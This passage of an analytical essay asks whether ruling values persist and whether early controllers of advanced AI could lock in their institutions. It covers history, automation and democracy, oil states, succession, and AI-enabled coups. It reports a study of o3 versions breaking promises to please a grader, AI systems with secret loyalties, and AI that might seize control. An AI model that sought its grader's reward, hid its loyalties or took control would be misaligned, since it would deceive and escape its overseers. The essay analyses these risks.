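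When Alesina and colleagues controlled for these attitudes, the income gap fell by about three quarters. This result may overstate the role of values, since people who do well may come to believe that hard work leads to success. However, the same attitudes appear among teenagers who have not started work.

The old families did not recover their political position and remain largely outside the Communist Party. Party members' households have a somewhat larger income advantage than these families do, without working longer hours. The old elite's outlook also did not spread to its neighbours. People in counties where land ownership had been most unequal are now less tolerant of inequality than people elsewhere.

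Slaveholding families in the American South recovered even faster. About half of the region's wealth before the Civil War consisted of enslaved people, and emancipation wiped out all of it, almost everywhere without compensation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compared white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those with larger shares had lost more by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had completely caught up by 1940.

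Marriage may have helped, because sons of slaveholders tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less. Skill at running plantations is a less likely explanation, since Ager and colleagues found similar recoveries in towns and in counties that grew little cotton in a 2019 working paper. Most of these families also kept their land, unlike China's landlords. The families caught up only with other Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich, about a quarter of the fathers' losses carried over to the sons and a tenth to the grandsons.

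A family can recover its wealth without keeping its ancestors' politics, but some of the slaveholders' racial attitudes seem to have lasted. Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen (2016) found that white Southerners from counties with more slavery in 1860 now express more resentment towards Black Americans and more opposition to affirmative action. They argue that white landowners encouraged racial hostility after emancipation because they still wanted cheap and obedient labour, and that parents then passed this hostility on to their children. If so, the attitudes lasted partly because the old elite still stood to gain from them after slavery ended. These correlations between counties are open to the same statistical objections as other persistence studies.

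### Does rapid change weaken inherited values?

Customs are most useful when conditions stay the same. Suppose a farming custom is worth 10 if it suits current conditions and nothing if it does not, while a new method is always worth 10, minus 3 for the effort of working it out. Following the custom is better only if the chance that conditions have changed since the last generation is below 30 per cent.

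Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this idea in a 2021 article. They estimated how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from AD 500 to 1900 in the places where different peoples' ancestors lived. People whose ancestors faced a more variable climate now attach less importance to tradition. Children of immigrants to the United States who have such ancestors are more likely to marry outside their group and less likely to speak their parents' language at home.

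If an unstable climate weakens tradition, fast technological change might also weaken it, including the values that rulers leave behind. This inference is reasonable but goes well beyond the data. Giuliano and Nunn compared peoples whose habits had formed over fourteen centuries, which is weak evidence about how a single period of rapid change affects people already alive. Customs also differ in how easily experience can correct them. A farmer who plants at the wrong time soon has a bad harvest, but someone with an outdated belief about who should rule may never notice any harm from it. New technology can also give governments better ways to teach their values, as radio did in Germany.

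In a 2000 article, Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker studied economic change more directly by comparing surveys taken in 65 societies between 1981 and 1998. People in richer societies were generally less religious and less deferential to authority, and people in service economies put more weight on tolerance and self-expression. But after Inglehart and Baker allowed for economic development, values still differed among societies with Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian and communist pasts.

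Differences between countries can last even as the values of each country change. If two countries score 20 and 50 on a scale of tolerance and both rise by 30 points, the gap is unchanged, but the first country now scores what the second did at the start. Inglehart and Baker also found that Catholics and Protestants in the same country tended to be more like each other than like members of their own church abroad. They concluded that schools and mass media now pass on much of what churches once taught. People therefore learn values from schools and media as well as from their families, and a government can control schools and media.

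### The American founders

The founders of the United States are a good test of how far early rulers can shape a country's future, because they wrote down many of their intentions and their constitution is still in force. The results are mixed:

| What the founders established or wanted | What happened | How |
|---|---|---|
| A separate president, Congress and federal courts | Survived | Judges and politicians reinterpreted their powers |
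| Equal votes for every state in the Senate | Survived | No state can lose its equal vote without its consent |
| No official national church | Survived and grew | Courts later applied the rule to the states |
| Electors who choose the president by their own judgement | Survived in form only | Parties were choosing loyal electors by 1800 |
| Politics without parties | Failed | The founders formed parties themselves in the 1790s |
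| Senators chosen by state legislatures | Reversed | Constitutional amendment, 1913 |
| Property or tax tests for voters in most states | Reversed | State reforms, mostly before 1860 |
| Almost no votes for women | Reversed | Long campaigns, state laws and an amendment in 1920 |
| Legal protection for slavery | Reversed | Civil war and an amendment in 1865 |

The rules that survived mostly concern how the parts of government work, whereas several of the reversals concern who counts as a full citizen. Even a rule that survives can change in effect. The largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest in 1790 and about 69 times as many in 2020, so equal votes in the Senate now favour small states far more than they did in the founders' time.

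The founders also did not all hold the same values. At the 1787 Constitutional Convention, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania denounced slavery and Charles Pinckney of South Carolina defended it. Opponents of slavery later quoted the Declaration of Independence's statement that all men are created equal, although a slaveholder had drafted it. This general principle lasted partly because people could use it against the practices of the men who had signed the Declaration.

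Technology strengthened American slavery before abolition. Some founders expected slavery to die out, but the cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, made it much more profitable. The number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. In March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. War broke out the following month, and too few states ratified the proposal.

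Abolition was a moral change as well as a military one, but the need for soldiers and workers strengthened the case for extending the vote. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. In his last speech, in April 1865, Abraham Lincoln said he would prefer to give the vote to Black men who had fought and to the "very intelligent". The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial restrictions on voting in 1870, although Southern states evaded it for most of the next century. In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson made a similar argument for women's suffrage, telling the Senate that women had been partners in the war.

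## Does democracy survive if rulers no longer need workers and soldiers?

If governments extended the vote partly because they needed people to fight and work, machines that do both jobs could put the vote at risk. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made this argument in a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?*. It has five steps:

1. For about five thousand years, nearly all states were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred.
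2. Trends of that length often reverse. Some Greek cities were close to democratic for a couple of centuries, and European witch-hunting rose and vanished over a similar period.
3. Industry made elites more afraid of revolt, because workers gathered in cities, could strike and served in mass armies. It also made elites less afraid of redistribution, because a car factory is harder to divide up than an estate, and because industrialists gained from an educated workforce.
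4. Machines will eventually do all work better and more cheaply than people, so human labour will lose nearly all its value.
5. Strikes and resistance to conscription would then be useless, and machines could put down protests. Many people might live on welfare payments and demand more of the elite's wealth, while the elite would no longer gain from educating them.

Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

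The first two steps are the weakest. One reader commented that "often" could mean 5 per cent of a very large number of trends and that some trends have lasted well over two centuries, and suggested a forecast closer to 50/50. Garfinkel welcomed the comment and noted that older records probably leave out many short-lived trends, so a proper count might find more reversals than historians usually mention, but he knew of no such count. The picture of five thousand years of dictatorship is also too simple, since Stasavage found that many early rulers needed the consent of the people or of local notables. The argument therefore depends mainly on its claims about industry and automation.

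### Losing influence without a coup

Garfinkel describes elites who would have reasons to take power from voters. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose control without anyone intending it. People influence states and markets directly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars, so a state that neglects them grows poorer and weaker. AI would remove this second kind of influence. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to rivals that did not. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less to lose if its citizens were poor or angry. Elections could continue, but AI companies' wealth would influence politics, and officials would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws.

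The economist Tyler Cowen is unconvinced by this argument in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He points out that any one person is already powerless against the rest of society, yet the rest rarely gang up on anyone. He doubts that AI systems in China and America would collude, and expects checks and balances to last. But the argument does not require collusion. Landowners did not have to conspire to stop hiring people to thresh grain, because each could buy a machine.

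Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as protest movements or a change in public opinion. This is a good objection for the period in which employers and armies still need people, because workers who saw full automation coming could strike for guarantees. It is weaker for the period afterwards, when strikes would no longer work and workers would have to rely on those guarantees.

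The researcher Tom Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that states would lose their incentive to put citizens first. But he doubts that all humans would lose power if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, because people would still own the companies and could tax any income that went to AI systems. He thinks a few capital owners, executives and officials would more likely hold most of the power. This difference matters for humanity's future, but either outcome would threaten democracy.

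Davidson also suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a share of the proceeds to invest, and let people spend only the returns. Citizens would have an income that didn't require new state payments every year. Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, criticises answers that move the problem from one part of society to another. Davidson's proposal is open to this criticism, because citizens would still depend on the state to protect their investments, even though the state would no longer need its citizens.

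In the discussion of that post, one reader asked why modern economies support so many people who do not work. Another answered that workers care about relatives who depend on them. Most workers also expect to grow old, so they have a reason to defend pensions. Neither reason would protect people if hardly anyone worked, unless the owners of the machines cared about them too.

### Railways and mass armies

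Before railways, armies largely fed themselves from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) uses data on 443 country-years of war in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, with country fixed effects.

France first made major use of railways in war in 1859. After that year, wartime armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. That share had averaged 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century. Armies did not grow significantly after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical, the share under arms fell to roughly its pre-1859 level. Countries with more railway track had larger armies, and those with cruise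 missiles had smaller ones.

The exact date of the change is uncertain. Great powers at war had 1.7 per cent of their people under arms in the nineteenth century, about the same as in the seventeenth. The figure rose to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth century, so most of the increase came with the two world wars. There is less evidence for the later decline because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

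The study explains the size of armies, but the link from armies to votes needs other evidence. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reports that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws passed around major wars. Britain's 1918 reform also passed during a war, although suffrage was still not universal because many women were excluded. Von Knebel gives less weight to fear of revolt, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt. The German monarchy fell in 1918 after sailors and soldiers mutinied, not because civilians owned guns.

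There is good evidence that democracy can outlast the need for mass armies, at least while governments still need workers and taxpayers. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country then took the vote away from any large group. Many more countries became democracies in the following decades.

Rulers also fought without relying on their own citizens before the age of mass armies. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century and more than four fifths of the forces under Swedish command in several key battles late in the Thirty Years War. But rulers had to pay these soldiers, and for that they still needed people who would pay taxes or lend money.

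### Oil as income without workers

Oil gives a government income that depends on few of its citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. One explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, so fewer people demand a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because oil states might be undemocratic for older reasons unrelated to oil, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found that, of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their regressions, which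 covered up to 163 countries, also showed no harmful effect on democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918, so the first century of data provides almost no evidence about oil's political effects. Tracking only oil states over time can also mislead, because they became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s while other countries democratised much more.

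The relationship between oil and democracy seems to have changed around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it democratized more than twice as often as those with it. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted countries as oil producers only if they produced at least $500 of oil per person.

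Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking control of their oil industries. Until the 1960s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit. According to one study they cite, governments' share rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The timing fits this explanation, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it without better data on nationalisation.

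The size of the effect is uncertain. In one model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the increase came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. These figures may be too low for dictatorships, because they average over all countries, and other studies find that oil keeps dictatorships in place without weakening existing democracies. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one.

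Oil's effect on democracy varies by place. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Dunning argues that a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, so the rich have less to fear from voters. Taxes on AI companies might not reassure the rich, since the rich would own the companies.

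Overall, the evidence favours Andersen and Ross for the period since about 1980. If AI income works like oil income, it is more likely to keep existing dictatorships in power than to turn democracies into dictatorships. Its effect would also depend on whether governments or private firms receive it. Norway's experience is only partly reassuring, because even oil-rich democracies need people to teach, build and fight, and full automation would remove that need.

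### When workers are better off not being needed

Many rulers and landlords who needed workers used force to keep them in place and hold their wages down. In *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2021), the political scientists David Samuels and Henry Thomson argue that farm machinery made landlords less hostile to democracy because they no longer needed to control a large workforce. They found that democracy was more likely to emerge and survive in countries where farming was more mechanised. These countries also tend to be richer and more urban, so machinery may not be the whole reason.

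The American South may be an example. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argued in a 1999 book that its politicians stopped resisting federal welfare programmes once machines could pick cotton, because planters no longer needed poor workers to depend on them. Many of the displaced workers moved to northern cities, where they could find other jobs and vote.

The two effects fit together if an elite accepts democracy when it costs less than repression. Democracy costs the elite money in higher wages and taxes. Repression costs money for police and soldiers, and also output lost to strikes and unrest. The table uses invented yearly costs:

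| Economy | Higher wages | Higher taxes | Total cost of democracy | Cost of repression | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with coerced workers | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25 | Repress |
| Mechanised farms, jobs in towns | 0 | 15 | 15 | 25 | Accept democracy |
| Full automation | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 | Repress |

The benefit that Samuels and Thomson describe should outweigh Garfinkel's effect when machines replace coerced workers who can find other jobs. Garfinkel's effect should be larger when machines replace nearly everyone, including the police and soldiers. In the last row, if repression still needed human police and cost 25, the elite would accept democracy even though nobody else had a job. With these numbers, automating the police and soldiers damages democracy more than automating other jobs does.

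### Are rich democracies safe?

Full automation could also make a society so rich that the elite would hardly notice the taxes. Boix is fairly optimistic for a similar reason. In the GovAI webinar *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he reported that about 6 per cent of poor democracies break down in a given year, but almost no very rich ones do. At that rate, half of the poor democracies would be gone in about eleven years. In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, he notes that incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than at the start of industrialisation, and argues that this should soften the political impact of automation.

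Whether wealth would still protect democracy depends on why it has done so. Boix thinks it was mainly because economic development made incomes more equal, and he warns that rising inequality could undermine democracy. Several Gulf monarchies have high average incomes without being democracies, which suggests that income alone is not enough when little of it comes from citizens' work. Boix also argues that people will tolerate some inequality if they think it is fair, for instance because it rewards effort. But in a fully automated economy, hardly anyone's income would depend on effort.

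So far, workers still receive a large share of income. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour's share of global income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004. In the United States, according to official figures, labour's share of income in businesses outside farming was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. The American decline began well before modern AI, and economists disagree about how much of it is due to automation, trade and the growing power of large firms.

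These declines are much smaller than the 15-point fall Boix reports for early industrial Britain. Yet labour's share may give little warning of full automation. If AI did most tasks cheaply but production still needed people for the rest, wages for the remaining tasks could stay high until machines could do those too.

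## Could the first controllers of advanced AI make their institutions permanent?

A ruler who no longer needs workers or soldiers can still die, lose a war or fall out with allies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove those dangers too, so an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. The argument is fairly strong if one institution already dominates the world and has AI systems that reliably do what it wants, but no firm or government is in that position today.

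### The argument in four steps

**Storing goals.** A written constitution leaves out most of what its drafters thought, and nobody can ask them about cases they did not foresee. An AI system could learn a founder's views in far more detail, and the institution could save the whole system as a digital file. It could correct errors in the file by comparing copies and using the majority value for each digit. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given digit, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The institution would also keep copies around the world so that a fire in one building could not destroy them all.

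**Delegating to loyal AI.** Every institution now depends on people who also want money, status and safety. AI systems that shared the institution's goals could do all the essential work instead, from commanding the army to running power stations. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that nobody has solved it, but argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version. Its AI would only need to be about as capable as people. It could also be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban faster rivals.

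**Checking for drift.** AI systems that keep learning might gradually change their goals. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often, test them, and have unchanged versions supervise those that had learned more. For hard cases, it could reload several copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. MacAskill's Forethought essay likens this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If an argument regularly changed the systems' views, the institution could keep them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophy and technological research.

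**Preventing disruption.** The last step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. With copies and supplies in many places, it could survive any local disaster. It could also watch everyone who might threaten it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for roughly as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, or six times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6 per cent of output. In the past, the price has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

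Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about storing goals and preventing disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would be loyal and that their goals would not drift, because they cannot list every way those goals might change. They are also more confident that an institution could last for millions of years than for trillions, partly because it could last for millions of years on Earth without changing at all. Complete stagnation is therefore the safest route to permanence, but many rulers might not want it.

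### Removing the old causes of turnover

The four causes of instability that *AGI and Lock-in* identifies would each need a different remedy:

| Cause | Past example | How AGI might remove it | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies | One power defeats the others, or they agree to unite |
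| Ageing and death | Soviet policy changed after Stalin died | AI systems do not age, and new medicine might stop people ageing | The ruler also avoids murder and overthrow |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A dominant institution could adopt or ban each invention | No invention lets a weak group defeat a much stronger one |
| Rebellion | Mutinies helped end the German monarchy in 1918 | Loyal AI replaces people who might refuse orders | The AI really is loyal, and nobody can hack it |

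Removing most of these causes would make institutions last much longer, but not forever. If each of the four causes added 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of losing power, the total yearly risk would be 4 per cent, and about 2 per cent of institutions would last a century. If three of the causes were removed, about 37 per cent would last a century, but almost none would last a thousand years.

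Foreign intervention may be the hardest to remove, because no country can do it alone. MacAskill argues that a government could use AI to entrench its institutions within its own borders, but they would last only as long as the country kept its share of world power, unless defence became so much easier than attack that conquest stopped. He adds that two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify how the other's systems worked.

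### How much does a ruler's death matter?

Ageing is easier to study than the other causes because so many rulers have died in office. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing. He put the average rule at about 12 years. Most dictators lose power long before old age, often to members of their own circle.

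But the average is a poor guide to the dictators who are hardest to remove. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied 181 leaders of autocracies other than monarchies between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, death in office was the most common way of losing power, at 31 per cent. Revolts removed 24 per cent and coups 10 per cent. Among personalist rulers who were also at least 65, half died in office. If natural death accounts for half of a ruler's risk of losing power, ending ageing would double the ruler's expected remaining time in power, provided the other risks stayed the same.

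The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders still average about 55. Longer lives may explain the rise, but so may better methods of holding on to power.

A ruler's natural death seldom ends the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that it is a poor opportunity for political change, unlike most other changes of leader. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) gives their figures for 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per cent. When leaders left in other ways, the regime survived one year in 43 per cent of cases and five years in 32 per cent.

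That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a revolution that destroys a regime also removes its leader and so counts as one of the "other ways". Still, the high survival rate after natural deaths makes sense, because the ruler's allies had chosen to support the system and usually agreed on a successor to protect their own positions. When the leader died, 22 per cent of regimes built around one person collapsed, compared with 6 per cent of those with strong parties or other institutions.

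Assassinations provide a cleaner test. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main results use only attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. Whether such an attack kills its target depends largely on luck. In 1939, for example, a bomb would probably have killed Hitler if he had stayed in a Munich beer hall for another 13 minutes.

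Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after their leader was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures. These effects were still visible ten years later, but nothing similar appeared in democracies.

These results are compatible with the evidence on natural deaths. An assassination takes a regime by surprise, whereas an ageing ruler's allies have time to prepare. Even an extra 13 per cent chance of democracy leaves most autocracies in place. But the risk to an autocracy accumulates as successive rulers die, and a ruler who never died would avoid it. If each ruler's death had a 13 per cent chance of ending autocracy, about 25 per cent of autocracies would survive ten deaths. Good Authority's figures imply that only about 4 per cent of natural deaths led to democracy within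 a year, and at that rate about two thirds would survive ten.

A succession can also change what a regime does without ending it. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Ending ageing might therefore do more to preserve a ruler's values than to preserve the regime, since regimes often survive a succession.

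Dictators usually avoid naming an heir, because an heir can become a rival. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept a powerful post. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe, the successor removed him from that post in January 2022 and arrested some of his allies.

An AI heir with the ruler's values and no ambitions of its own would solve the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI system to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. But *AGI and Lock-in* warns that digital copies of a person could come into conflict, since each might pursue its own happiness. This risk would be especially high with copies of Stalin.

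### Lock-in escape velocity

Leaders could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in office for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten-year term. If each term is twice as long as the last but only half as risky, their chance of surviving every term is

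0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which settles near 81 per cent. The table compares this with two less favourable cases.

| Years since the start | Terms double, risk per term halves | Terms double, risk stays at 10% per term | Risk stays at 10% every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70 | 83% | 73% | 48% |
| 310 | 82% | 59% | 4% |
| 10,230 | 81% | 35% | 0% |

If the risk stays at 10 per cent per term, the leaders' chance of remaining in power eventually falls towards zero, even if the terms keep doubling in length. But it falls so slowly that it would still be about one in three after ten thousand years.

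The leaders have a chance of keeping power forever only if their risks of losing it in each term add up to a finite number. Risks that fall steadily may still not meet this condition. If the risk in each term is 10 per cent divided by the number of the term, it falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 3.3 per cent and so on, but the total grows without limit and the leaders would eventually lose power.

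History provides little support for the favourable case. The risk that a constitution will end falls with age, but perhaps only because weak ones fail early. Premodern states seem to have become more vulnerable as they aged. MacAskill replies that past rulers lacked the technology to control what came after them. That is true, but it doesn't show that the new technology would reduce the risk quickly enough to make institutions permanent.

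His case that leaders would try is stronger. Advanced AI might help terrorists make biological weapons, which would give leaders a good public reason to build surveillance systems, and those systems would also protect their power. Longer lives would give them more to lose. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that if AI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, leaders might need far more stable institutions just to survive for a natural lifetime. Once they had built these, making them last longer might take little extra effort.

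The process could also begin before the technology exists. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have achieved this permanence, if the United States wins the race to advanced AI and builds institutions based on the founders' liberal values. He expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgement, not the result of a model.

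### Lock-in by the first controllers or by someone else?

Even if somebody eventually achieves lock-in, the first controllers may have lost power by then. Let *h* be the yearly chance that those in control lose it, and *q* the yearly chance that whoever is in control locks in their institutions. If both are constant and only one can happen first, the chance that the first controllers are the ones who achieve lock-in is

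*q* / (*q* + *h*)

In the table, *h* comes from the historical survival data. The values of *q* are invented, because nobody has observed a lock-in of this kind.

| If the first controllers are as durable as | *h* | Chance if *q* is 1% | Chance if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical constitution | 3.6% | 22% | 74% |
| A typical autocratic regime | 5% | 17% | 67% |
| A typical autocratic leader | 14% | 7% | 42% |

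The first controllers' chance of making their institutions permanent depends only on the ratio between *q* and *h*. If advanced AI made both lock-in and the loss of power ten times as likely each year, that chance would stay the same. It would rise only if AI helped them entrench themselves proportionally more than it helped their rivals replace them.

The formula also assumes that someone will eventually achieve lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state becomes a near-certainty over a long enough period. The arithmetic is correct, but the yearly chance could fall towards zero if societies learned to prevent lock-in.

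### Would the AI systems stay loyal?

Preventing drift is harder than storing a file, because old rules have to be applied to new facts. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and someone later learns to make digital copies of people. To decide whether each copy gets a vote, a reloaded version of the original AI would first have to learn what a copy is, and its answer might depend on how it learned this. Comparing many reloaded versions would reveal disagreements, but not which answer the founders would have chosen. An institution could avoid such cases by banning the technology, but any rivals might then overtake it.

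Training may also produce AI systems that only appear loyal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model followed their developers' wishes or those of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Take an early and a late version of the model from a training run that included no safety training.
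2. Train one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty.
3. Train another copy on documents in which these preferences are the other way round.
4. Give each copy a coding task that it can finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The model also increasingly favoured what the grader rewarded on 14 coding tests.

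A ruler might therefore believe that an AI system was loyal to the constitution when it was really following whoever scored its work. Ordinary tests might not reveal this, because both systems would behave identically as long as the grader rewarded loyalty. That weakens the part of the lock-in argument that relies on testing. However, o3 dates from 2025, these versions had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately gave them false beliefs. The study shows that training can create the problem, but not how common it would be in systems that a careful government chose.

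*AGI and Lock-in* answers doubts about alignment by arguing that a dominant institution could take as long as it needed to understand its AI. This is hard to reconcile with escape velocity, which would require leaders to entrench themselves early, while they still had rivals and little time for testing.

AI systems that were disloyal to their first controllers might take control themselves and make their own goals permanent, so ordinary politics would not necessarily return. Doubts about alignment are therefore stronger evidence against lock-in by the first controllers than against lock-in in general.

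### Who controls the most capable AI now?

As of late 2026, a few companies control the most capable AI. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google is another leading developer, and Chinese firms make the best models that anyone can download and run.

These developers depend on other companies. Jedlička writes that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from banks, investors and government agencies. His list omits Anthropic, so it is a better guide to who supplies the chips, data centres and money than to who trains the best models. A developer that tried to seize political power would need these suppliers to cooperate, or at least not to notice.

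Such divisions are a serious obstacle to lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* considers a case in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up one institution, and regards disagreement among them as a much bigger obstacle than cost. It also suggests that AI could make agreement easier, because rivals who distrust each other could design AI systems to represent a compromise and then give those systems the power to enforce it.

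Governments also have power over the developers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

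The FTC can investigate a company and take it to court, but it does not direct the company's models. Its demands show that developers still answer to a state with courts and police. They may become less answerable if governments come to rely on them for defence. Jedlička notes that the US administration considers the industry critical to military dominance, and that China's government is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

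### Could a small group seize control?

Even to take over a single country, plotters have needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard.

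Davidson and his co-authors identify three political conditions that would make such a coup easier:

- AI systems in the army and government obey one leader instead of the law.
- Some of these systems have secret loyalties that officials do not know about.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than everyone else's.

Exclusive access to advanced AI already exists to some degree. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that the companies had found these models hard to control in internal tests, which would make them unreliable tools for a coup.

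Most proposed safeguards try to restore the need for cooperation. Governments could require military AI to obey the law, let independent experts inspect it for hidden loyalties, and give several branches of government access to equally capable systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries.

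They argue that agreements to share power have to come before AI greatly accelerates research, because political institutions are slow. If a century of technological progress took ten years, a country that voted every four years would go through forty years' worth of change between elections. A leader could gain a decisive advantage and use it before voters could respond.

People might resist well before then. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution and barely covers how voters, workers, rival companies and foreign governments might try to stop that institution from gaining power. But fear of a takeover could also drive a leader to seize control first. MacAskill points out that people who expect a fascist takeover might think it reckless not to lock in their own values.

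## Does competition erode an early lead?

The first controllers of advanced AI will probably have rivals, who can undo an early lead in two ways. Rivals can remove the controllers by conquering them or taking their customers. They can also force the controllers to drop any aim or custom that puts them at a disadvantage, so that the same people stay in charge but end up governing by values they would once have rejected. Under other conditions, a lead grows or everyone keeps their initial share.

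### Rulers who refuse a useful technology

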